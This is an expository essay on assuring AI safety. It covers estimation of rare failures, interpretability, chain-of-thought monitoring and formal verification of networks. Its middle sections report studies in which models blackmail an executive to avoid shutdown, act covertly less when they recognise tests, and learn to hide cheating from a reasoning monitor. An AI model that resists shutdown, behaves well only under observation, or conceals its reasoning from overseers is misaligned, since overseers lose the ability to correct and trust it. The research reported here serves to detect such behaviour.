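The doubt contributes a thousand times as much as the claimed failure rate. Even a short successful test would rule out the extreme worst case. But anyone who claims a rate of 10⁻⁹ must also explain why the chance of having misunderstood the system is similarly small, and few experts could do that for a neural network.

Engineers can also combine several imperfect components. If three programs each fail on one input in a million and a majority vote decides, the vote fails about three times in a trillion, provided that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli doubted that the failures would be independent. In an experiment they cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran the versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly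 because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. A car with cameras and radar has the same problem if fog or an unusual pedestrian makes both fail, and measuring how often they fail together takes as long as testing the whole car.

Simulation makes trials much cheaper. A company can run thousands of simulated cars at once, faster than real time, and test the same software version throughout, so three billion hours may be affordable. But if real pedestrians do things that simulated ones never do, more simulated hours will not reveal the difference.

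Engineers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur, as in the University of Virginia's CRASH project. A search can find in an afternoon a failure that ordinary driving would produce once in a decade. But engineers can't tell from the number of failures found how often they would happen in ordinary driving, and a poor search may find none even if they exist.

Engineers can use a technique called importance sampling to estimate how often rare failures happen, rather than only search for them. They make dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. If they draw situations x from a distribution q instead of the real one, p, they count each failure with weight p(x)/q(x). Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars on one trip in ten million, and the simulator makes this happen on one trip in ten. Each resulting collision then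 counts as one millionth of a collision. If the car hits the child on 500 of 10,000 simulated trips, the estimated rate is 0.05 × 10⁻⁶, or one collision in 20 million real trips. Ordinary simulation would need about 20 million trips to produce one. The estimate still depends on an accurate p. If children really run out ten times as often as p assumes, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate.

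### Measuring the right thing in a language model

A test of a language model usually consists of written tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers first have to ask whether the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a test of "harmlessness" counts how often a chatbot refuses questions that contain words such as "poison". A chatbot that reacts only to those words will score very well, but it will also refuse a parent who asks how to treat a child poisoned by bleach, and help someone who asks for a poison under another name.

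A test with construct validity can still lack predictive validity. The medical exam questions in Bean and colleagues' experiment may have measured knowledge well, but the scores didn't predict what happened in use. Researchers can check predictive validity only by collecting outcomes from use and comparing them with the earlier scores. Waymo's mileage and crash reports provide such outcomes for cars. For chatbots, the evidence is mostly in private conversations, and a patient who followed bad advice may never report what happened.

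The National Academies found major gaps in the science and practice of testing learned systems, and noted that researchers usually test models only for accuracy on a particular task. These gaps matter even when there are many tests. Ten thousand refusals in the poison test would put a 0.03% bound on how often the chatbot answers questions containing the word "poison", but not on how often it helps poisoners.

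### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Even if researchers have defined exactly which output they fear and which inputs the model will receive, the output may be too rare to appear in any practical test, yet common enough that a model with millions of users produces it every day.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They asked how often small language models, with one, two or four layers, would choose a particular word fragment next when given random input of a certain kind. The true probabilities, which they measured by running the models on more than four billion inputs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then tried to estimate the same probabilities with about 65,000 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually not find a single case of the model choosing that fragment.

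One group of methods used importance sampling, using the model's gradients to find inputs that made the output more likely. Another group fitted a simple probability distribution to the numbers inside the network and calculated how often they would reach values that produce the output. Both groups did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. The experiment shows that researchers can sometimes estimate how likely an output is even when they can't observe it. But the models were tiny, and choosing a particular word fragment is a much more precisely defined event than giving dangerous advice.

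Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues studied much larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so each question has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. This probability is tiny for most questions, but a company with a billion users has to worry about the few for which it is larger. The researchers estimated the probability for each question in a modest test and looked at how the highest values grew as they added questions. If p is the probability for the riskiest of n questions, −ln(−ln p) rises roughly in a straight line with ln n, so they could extend the line to estimate p for larger sets of questions.

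For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in a thousand attempts. The line then predicts a rate of about 3% for the riskiest of 10,000 questions and 18% for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who had asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

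Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour such as help with dangerous chemistry for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. Their method improves on the 3/n rule because it uses near misses as well as failures. It still requires later questions to come from the same source as the test questions. That condition fails if attackers learn from each refusal, or if the model can tell test questions from later ones.

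### Models that recognise a test

Language models have read a great deal about AI tests and can often recognise one, and they may behave differently when they do. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the cases where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

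This doesn't prove that the belief changed the behaviour, since something else in a given run may have influenced both. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI provided better evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers increased this awareness, the model acted covertly less often, and when they reduced it, covert actions became more frequent. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model recognising the tests.

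Testing gives a weaker bound on a model's failure rate if the model can recognise tests. If it recognises 90% of them and behaves well in all of those, only the other 10% provide information about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is 30/n rather than 3/n. In practice, researchers don't know the percentage. They can make tests more realistic, but a more capable model may detect subtler clues, and a model that stops writing that it might be in a test may still recognise one.

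### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers never intended. It rated the risk as of July "low", one step up from "very low". The absence of past catastrophes could not have supported either rating. Three years without a catastrophe, taken alone, are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 63%, and Anthropic had replaced its models several times in that period. The company had to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of what its models can do and how they behave, and on its safeguards.

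In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. In May it assessed the company's argument about the risks of automated AI research. In October it reviewed the new claim about misalignment. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

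This conclusion is weaker than "low risk" suggests. Evidence that a model can't cause a catastrophe is easier to get than evidence that it wouldn't, because researchers can give it difficult tasks and see whether it fails. Even that evidence assumes the model is performing as well as it can, and it no longer applies once a more capable model replaces the one tested. Evidence about how a model would behave if it had the opportunity has to come from tests it may recognise as tests, or from monitoring its real work. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the published evidence suggested.

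## Whether safety requires transparency

Tests can't establish how a model will behave in situations unlike the tests, so many researchers want to look inside it instead. *Science of Safe AI* opens with the complaint that users can't see how today's complex models reason and that the models come with no safety guarantees. Whether the lack of transparency explains the lack of guarantees depends on what people want to see and what they want guaranteed.

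### What people mean by transparency

"Transparency" sometimes just means disclosure, as when a company publishes its training data, test results or model weights. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes opacity caused by secrecy, by the reader's lack of technical training, and by the scale and mathematics of machine learning. Disclosure removes only the secrecy. If the maker of a medical chatbot published every weight, outsiders could run and test the model, but they still couldn't work out from the weights how it produces its answers.

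The maker of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether someone will be arrested again, keeps how it works secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) infers from the tool's documentation that people could understand it if they were allowed to see it.

Some people want an algorithm they can read. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. No type of model has these properties automatically. A decision tree with thousands of branches can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Even a short formula can mislead readers. For example, the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk may be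 positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things we can know about a program: which algorithm it carries out, how its code does so, and what happened in a particular run. We can lack any one of them while having the others. For instance, an engineer can trace how every neuron in a small network responds to an image and still not know what rule the network follows. Knowing what happened in a particular run matters because some faults appear in neither the algorithm nor the code. Creel gives the example of telescopes on balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer's memory and corrupt the data.

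A doctor may only want one output explained. LIME, a method that Creel discusses, makes many small changes to a case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The doctor might learn that "headache" counted towards a diagnosis of flu and "no fatigue" counted against it. LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it describes how the model behaves near one case without showing how the model works.

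The most demanding kind of transparency is a causal account, which identifies the internal parts that produce a behaviour and predicts what would happen if someone changed them. For a medical chatbot, researchers might find a group of units that respond to signs of a stroke, and show that the chatbot stops recommending emergency care when they switch those units off. Safety engineers would benefit most from this kind of transparency, because it could help them predict how a system would respond to messages that nobody has sent yet.

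### The argument from opacity

The case for thinking that opaque models can't be guaranteed safe has four premises:

1. A safety guarantee needs grounds for expecting good behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried.
2. Tests supply no such grounds, because they cover only the inputs tested.
3. Only knowledge of the mechanism supplies them.
4. Opaque models withhold that knowledge.

It is reasonable to demand grounds that extend beyond the tested inputs, since a guarantee without them would only record past results. The claim that tests can't provide such grounds is too strong, because passing many independent tests does limit the likely failure rate on further inputs from the same source, even if the network is opaque. Tests don't provide these grounds when the new inputs come from a different source, or when the tolerable failure rate is too low to measure.

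Some alternatives to testing don't require knowledge of the mechanism. For a small network, a computer can use the weights to prove that the output stays within set limits for every input in a given range, without anyone knowing what the units represent. Engineers can also restrict what a network is able to do. For example, a mechanical limiter can hold a delivery robot to walking pace whatever speed its network outputs.

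These alternatives don't help much with a medical chatbot. The National Academies judge it infeasible to scale existing proof methods to foundation models, and no simple device can limit the harm that advice can cause.

Developers already have every weight of an opaque model, but they lack a description of its mechanism short enough for a person to follow. Opacity in this sense is a matter of degree, and research can reduce it.

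Knowing how a model works isn't enough to make it safe. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given patients with asthma less of the treatment that had kept them alive. A doctor who can read such a model might notice the problem, but only if they know how hospitals treat asthma.

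Some dangers don't show up in the model. Creel points out that risk scores for reoffending often rely on past arrests. If the police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, someone who looks only at the algorithm or its code will not discover this.

The argument therefore fails as a general claim about opaque models. It is strongest for large models that people use in conditions the tests didn't cover, where engineers have neither a representative sample nor a proof.

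### Drugs whose mechanism nobody knows

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Patients take both because experience and trials have shown that they work. The philosopher Alex John London and others argue that hospitals should treat opaque models in the same way. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this position reliabilism and describes it as an argument from consistency, in which doctors who accept an unexplained drug once its benefit is established should accept an unexplained model on the same kind of evidence.

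Requiring explanations can also lead to more deaths. Suppose an opaque model misses 2% of tumours and an interpretable one misses 4%. Among 10,000 patients with tumours, a hospital that chose the interpretable model would miss 200 more. A convincing explanation may also be false. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, based on a plausible theory of how the disease spreads, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

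Critics reply that models are unlike drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, quotes the objection that a drug's measured effect often carries over to ordinary practice, whereas a model may do much worse in another hospital in the same city. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* compares models with radiography machines, which only specialists may operate. These specialists must have some understanding of the machines because the machines can fail in ways that their users need to control.

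Both replies have some merit, but the one about hospitals is stronger. A tablet has the same chemical composition in every hospital, and its manufacturer doesn't change the active ingredient every few months. A developer may replace a model that often, and the earlier trial then doesn't cover the new one.

Drug trials also establish less than the comparison suggests. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them dies from it, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is one in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm after approving a drug. People may accept that bound for a medicine that treats a serious illness, but it is a million times looser than one in a billion.

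London's comparison shows that it can be reasonable to rely on something nobody understands. But hospitals that want to rely on a model as they rely on a drug would have to test it on patients like their own, repeat the tests after important updates and watch for harm afterwards.

### Models built to be readable

Rudin wants developers to design models from the start so that people can understand them, at least for decisions with serious consequences. She calls it a myth that this necessarily makes the models less accurate.

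Her best-known example is a competitor to COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS produced three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. They predict that someone will be arrested within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. It made each kind of error about as often as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms also leave more room for mistakes. If clerks get 1% of the answers wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

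CORELS finds such rules by searching for the list f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but mathematical shortcuts let it find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

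Rudin distrusts using a simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the simple model's predictions always matched the original's, nobody would need the original, and if they match in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%. Even when the predictions match, the simple model may give the wrong reason for them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in American data. A simple model based on race could reproduce many of its predictions and lead a judge to think that the original uses race.

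Rudin expects accurate, readable models to exist because many models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. The larger this set of good models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. She admits that this is a hypothesis. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues treated the existence of many equally good models as a danger when they found that networks with equal test scores behaved differently on altered images. But if the data don't determine the model, developers can at least choose one they can read.

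### Tables, images and language

The evidence for Rudin's view is best for tables of data, with a row for each person and a column for each measurement, such as age or blood pressure. Many readable models for tables add up a separate curve for each column:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

With an additive model, a doctor can see from the curve for age how the predicted risk changes with age. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), these models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, but do worse when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many columns.

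The Explainable Boosting Machine is an additive model that can also include terms for some pairs of columns. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of methods for tabular data, its best version had a rating of 1,292, while the best model overall, which is opaque, had 1,569. The ratings work like those in chess, so the opaque model would be expected to win on about five data sets out of six.

But the losses were mostly modest. On average, the best method for each data set had an error 14.4% lower than the readable model's. If the readable model's error were 10%, for example, the best method's would be about 8.6%. The best method's error was on average 6.4% lower than that of the best opaque model.

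Opaque models have improved since then. On the November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), foundation models for tabular data held the top places, and the top model won about 95% of its comparisons with other methods. Readable models may therefore have fallen further behind.

Rudin would object that a benchmark keeps the data fixed. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed data set. The team gained much more by reading the models, finding errors in the records and correcting them. A benchmark can't measure this benefit, so a developer should try both kinds of model and allow time to improve the data.

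Trying readable models takes some work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable Boosting Machines and a method that searches for formulas were usually best at predicting quantities. But no method was reliably best at sorting cases into two categories, and the researchers couldn't predict from a data set's properties which would do best. Methods that aim for the smallest possible model also took much longer to train.

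Images are harder because a single pixel means almost nothing. If a pedestrian moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel in that part of the image changes, so a model with one curve per pixel would be useless. Rudin and her colleagues built networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, the network finds that the bird's head resembles one stored example and its throat another, and it adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. But opaque layers still calculate the similarities, so a birdwatcher can see which parts the network matched but not why it counted them as similar.

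Nobody has built a language model whose workings people can read and that performs as well as the leading chatbots. Rudin's proposed law would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions only if an equally accurate readable one existed. That might rule out COMPAS, but it would leave the medical chatbot on the market, and its developers would have to study the network they already have.

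### Saliency maps

One of the oldest ways to study an image network is to colour the pixels that affect its answer. The simplest version of such a saliency map uses the gradient. If s is the network's score for "pedestrian" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map shows

mᵢ = |∂s/∂xᵢ|

A pixel is bright on a saliency map if a small change to it would change the model's score a lot. The National Academies describe such explanations as "data debuggers", because they can help engineers find misleading patterns in the training data. For example, a map might show that a pneumonia model depends on a scanner's mark at the edge of the X-ray. But someone has to look at the maps, which the National Academies consider too labour-intensive at present.

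A map also doesn't show what the network does with the pixels. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky produced almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". A researcher who published only the map for the correct answer would give readers false confidence in the network.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. One test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer. Since the weights contain everything the network has learned, a map that explains its behaviour should change. Another test trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could learn no real connection between image and label. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from some popular methods, including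 Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly depended on the weights or the labels. An engineer using these methods could therefore see a convincing outline of a pedestrian even if the network had learned nothing.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes these tests, arguing that their results depend on the task. If an image contains only one object, a map may highlight it whatever the network's weights are. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

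This shows that the method can respond to what a network has learned. But the researchers could recognise a correct map only because they had designed the task, whereas doctors looking at a map of a real X-ray usually don't know what the correct map would be.

### Sparse autoencoders

Saliency maps connect a network's input to its output but don't show what happens in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside the network, called activations. They would like each unit to stand for one concept, but most units respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept its own pattern across many units.

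Suppose a network has only two units and three concepts, "stroke", "poison" and "bridge". It represents them by the patterns

stroke = (1, 0), poison = (−0.5, 0.87), bridge = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a message is about poison, both units are active, and neither means "poison" by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to recover the concepts. In this example it would have three units, one for each pattern. Each unit multiplies the two activations by the numbers in its pattern, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. For the poison message, the totals are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so only the "poison" unit is active.

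In a real model nobody knows the patterns beforehand, so researchers have to learn them. They run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations x at some layer. The autoencoder turns each x into a much longer list of numbers f, called features, and then tries to reconstruct x from them:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σfᵢ

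The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the rest penalises using many features at once. Researchers then name a feature based on the passages that activate it most, and change it inside the original model to see whether the model's behaviour changes as the name suggests.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers raised its activation far above its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature had a causal effect, but it doesn't prove that the label describes everything the feature does.

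The autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations also loses some information. When OpenAI's researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. A safety-relevant behaviour could depend on the lost information.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a test of sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Some messages were in styles that the training examples didn't contain. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples, was almost perfect, even on these unfamiliar messages. Detectors that used a small number of autoencoder features did clearly worse on them. Probes trained on the reconstructed activations did worse too,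 which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful information. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

This is a good reason to prefer the probe when a developer knows which behaviour to look for and has labelled examples. But a probe for harmful requests will not reveal problems that nobody has thought of, and sparse autoencoders may still be useful for finding those.

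In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders, while the team that could only chat with the model failed. The training data also contained important clues, so the experiment supports giving auditors full access more than it supports any one method.

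### Circuit tracing

A list of active features doesn't show how they produce an answer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a way to find out for a single prompt. The researchers first train a more readable substitute for part of the model, made of features like those of a sparse autoencoder. They then run the prompt and hold fixed the numbers that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. They also add a correction for the substitute's errors, so that its output on this prompt exactly matches the original model's.

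With those numbers fixed, each feature's direct effect on later features is linear, and the researchers can calculate it. They graph only the largest effects. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it by suppressing or replacing features in that model.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore did use the intermediate step, and the researchers had correctly predicted the effect of a change that ordinary tests can't make.

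The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a graph could take hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and each graph covers only one prompt. The correction may also hide an important part of the calculation. A developer therefore can't use such graphs to show that a chatbot will never give dangerous advice, though they could help explain why it gave a particular piece of bad advice.

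### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. But the written reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that calculated its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

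A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may have different rates, but a developer can't assume that reasoning is complete just because it sounds sensible.

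The experiment may make written reasoning look less useful than it is, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. METR repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that took several steps to use, and found that the models almost always revealed them. Written reasoning may therefore be most informative on the difficult tasks where a model could do the most damage, as long as the model needs to write down its steps.

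In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers also penalised the programming model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Developers who train a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning may therefore lose one of their best ways to detect harmful thoughts.

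### Explanations that predict behaviour

Funders now ask for more than plausible explanations. For its 2026 grants, Schmidt Sciences wants to know when a model's written reasoning is faithful and when it only makes the model look aligned. It also asks when changing a model's internal features works better than further training on its behaviour. Researchers need such comparisons because a method can produce striking examples and still perform worse than a simpler one, as the results on sparse autoencoders show.

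In AI Forge, DARPA similarly wants researchers to establish which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress. It objects that many current methods show only that some feature mattered. In 2026 it still considered causal interpretability limited to academic demonstrations, and said that existing methods don't scale to larger models. Automating the work could help, but DARPA warns that it could also produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make operators trust a system too much.

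Finding the cause of a failure is harder with AI agents, because they act in many steps and the failure may start long before anyone notices it. DARPA wants tools that can trace an agent's goals, plans, use of software and changes to its memory. It also wants ways to find the cause when investigators have no access to the model's internals, as will often happen when a customer buys the model from another company.

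Researchers can test a causal claim by making predictions from it. Suppose a team believes that a medical chatbot recommends emergency care because certain features respond to signs of a stroke. The team could predict which of 1,000 new messages will activate those features, what the chatbot will answer, and how its answers will change when the team suppresses the features. Some of the messages could be in a dialect that earlier tests left out. If the predictions are correct, the team has better grounds than a test score for expecting good advice in other unfamiliar cases. If they are wrong, the team learns that its explanation is unreliable before a patient's care depends on it.

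## What can be proved or bounded about a neural network

A guarantee about a neural network can be a proof based on its weights or a statistical bound, and neither requires understanding how the network works. Such guarantees hold only under stated conditions, and a correct one can still provide little evidence about whether a pedestrian or a patient is safe.

### The parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee is a claim, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets a specification under stated assumptions about its environment. For the pedestrian camera, an engineer might use a computer proof to guarantee that this version of the network still reports the pedestrian in a certain photograph if no pixel value changes by more than 1%. If the car maker retrains the network, the guarantee no longer applies, because the proof used the old weights.

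That example is a worst-case guarantee, which has the form

for every x in X, the property P holds of f(x)

Here f is the network and X is the set of inputs that the assumptions allow. No probabilities appear, and a single exception in X makes the claim false. A probabilistic guarantee has the form

Pr[ Pr(f fails on x) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is the failure rate on new cases x from some distribution D. The outer one allows for bad luck in choosing the test cases. For example, the 3/n rule gives ε = 0.0003 and δ = 0.05 for a camera that makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test images.

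Engineers have to define X and P precisely to get a worst-case guarantee. *Science of Safe AI* points out that formal verification often can't deal with properties that concern meaning, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian, because these typically have no analytical form. Engineers need only a sample of images for a probabilistic guarantee, but they have to assume that future images will come from the same source.

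### A proof by hand

A very small network shows how a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, does its work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Many networks use ReLU as their fixed function. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output y never exceeds 1. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs.

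The simplest method tracks the range of every number in the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose. y could reach 2 only if both units output 1 at once, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

The engineer can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases:

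- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0, so y = x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so y ≤ 1 for all of them.

Splitting works because a ReLU unit is either on, passing its total through unchanged, or off, giving zero. Once a case fixes every unit as on or off, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to bound. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with n units may need 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Real problems usually need fewer, because many units stay on, or stay off, for every input in X, and many combinations are impossible.

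A verifier can also avoid splits by using better bounds. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, and the proof needs no cases. The best current verifiers calculate such lines through the whole network on graphics processors and split into cases only where the result is still too loose, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

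### Collision avoidance

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, showed that a computer could verify a network built for a serious purpose. They adapted the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints, to handle ReLU units, considering a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when necessary.

The method was tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its 45 networks have 300 units each and take five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Each network scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. One of the ten properties tested is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

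Checking one property on one network originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes per check. They proved the property in 139 cases and in the other 47 found a counterexample, which is a situation where the network gives advice that the property forbids. A counterexample doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, but it gives engineers an exact situation to examine.

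ACAS Xu suits this method because its inputs have a physical meaning, so an engineer can define "directly ahead" as a range of angles. The pedestrian camera receives only pixel values, and no range of pixel values corresponds to "a person directly ahead".

### How hard verification is

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They did so by turning a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. A typical clause is "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so the unit

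ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such unit per clause gives zero exactly when the whole list holds. The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output to rule these out. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) does this, since for x between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. A verifier that can tell whether both sums can be zero at once has solved the puzzle.

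A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT and thousands of other problems that computer scientists consider hard. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

Until recently, researchers could use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to make the stronger claim that verification must take exponential time. Under the hypothesis, the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the construction above carries this over to verification. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, so the hypothesis no longer supports the claim.

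This doesn't make today's verifiers faster. The new algorithms may still take far too long on large problems, and translating a real network into 3-SAT can produce an enormous formula. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest networks of a given size, which may be very different from the one an engineer wants to check.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

The competition gives each verifier a network, a property and a time limit, and the verifier must prove the property, produce a counterexample or give up. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

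| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Settled by the winner | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise drones on collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice obeys ten rules | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Classify medical and other sentences | 4,000 | Rewording doesn't change the class | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 |
| Certify controllers as safe | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays in a safe set | 12 of 12 | 6 |
| Recognise objects in a room | 466,000–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements don't change the label | 99 of 100 | 93 |
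| Sort small photographs into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | Slight pixel changes don't change the label | 160 of 200 | 127 |

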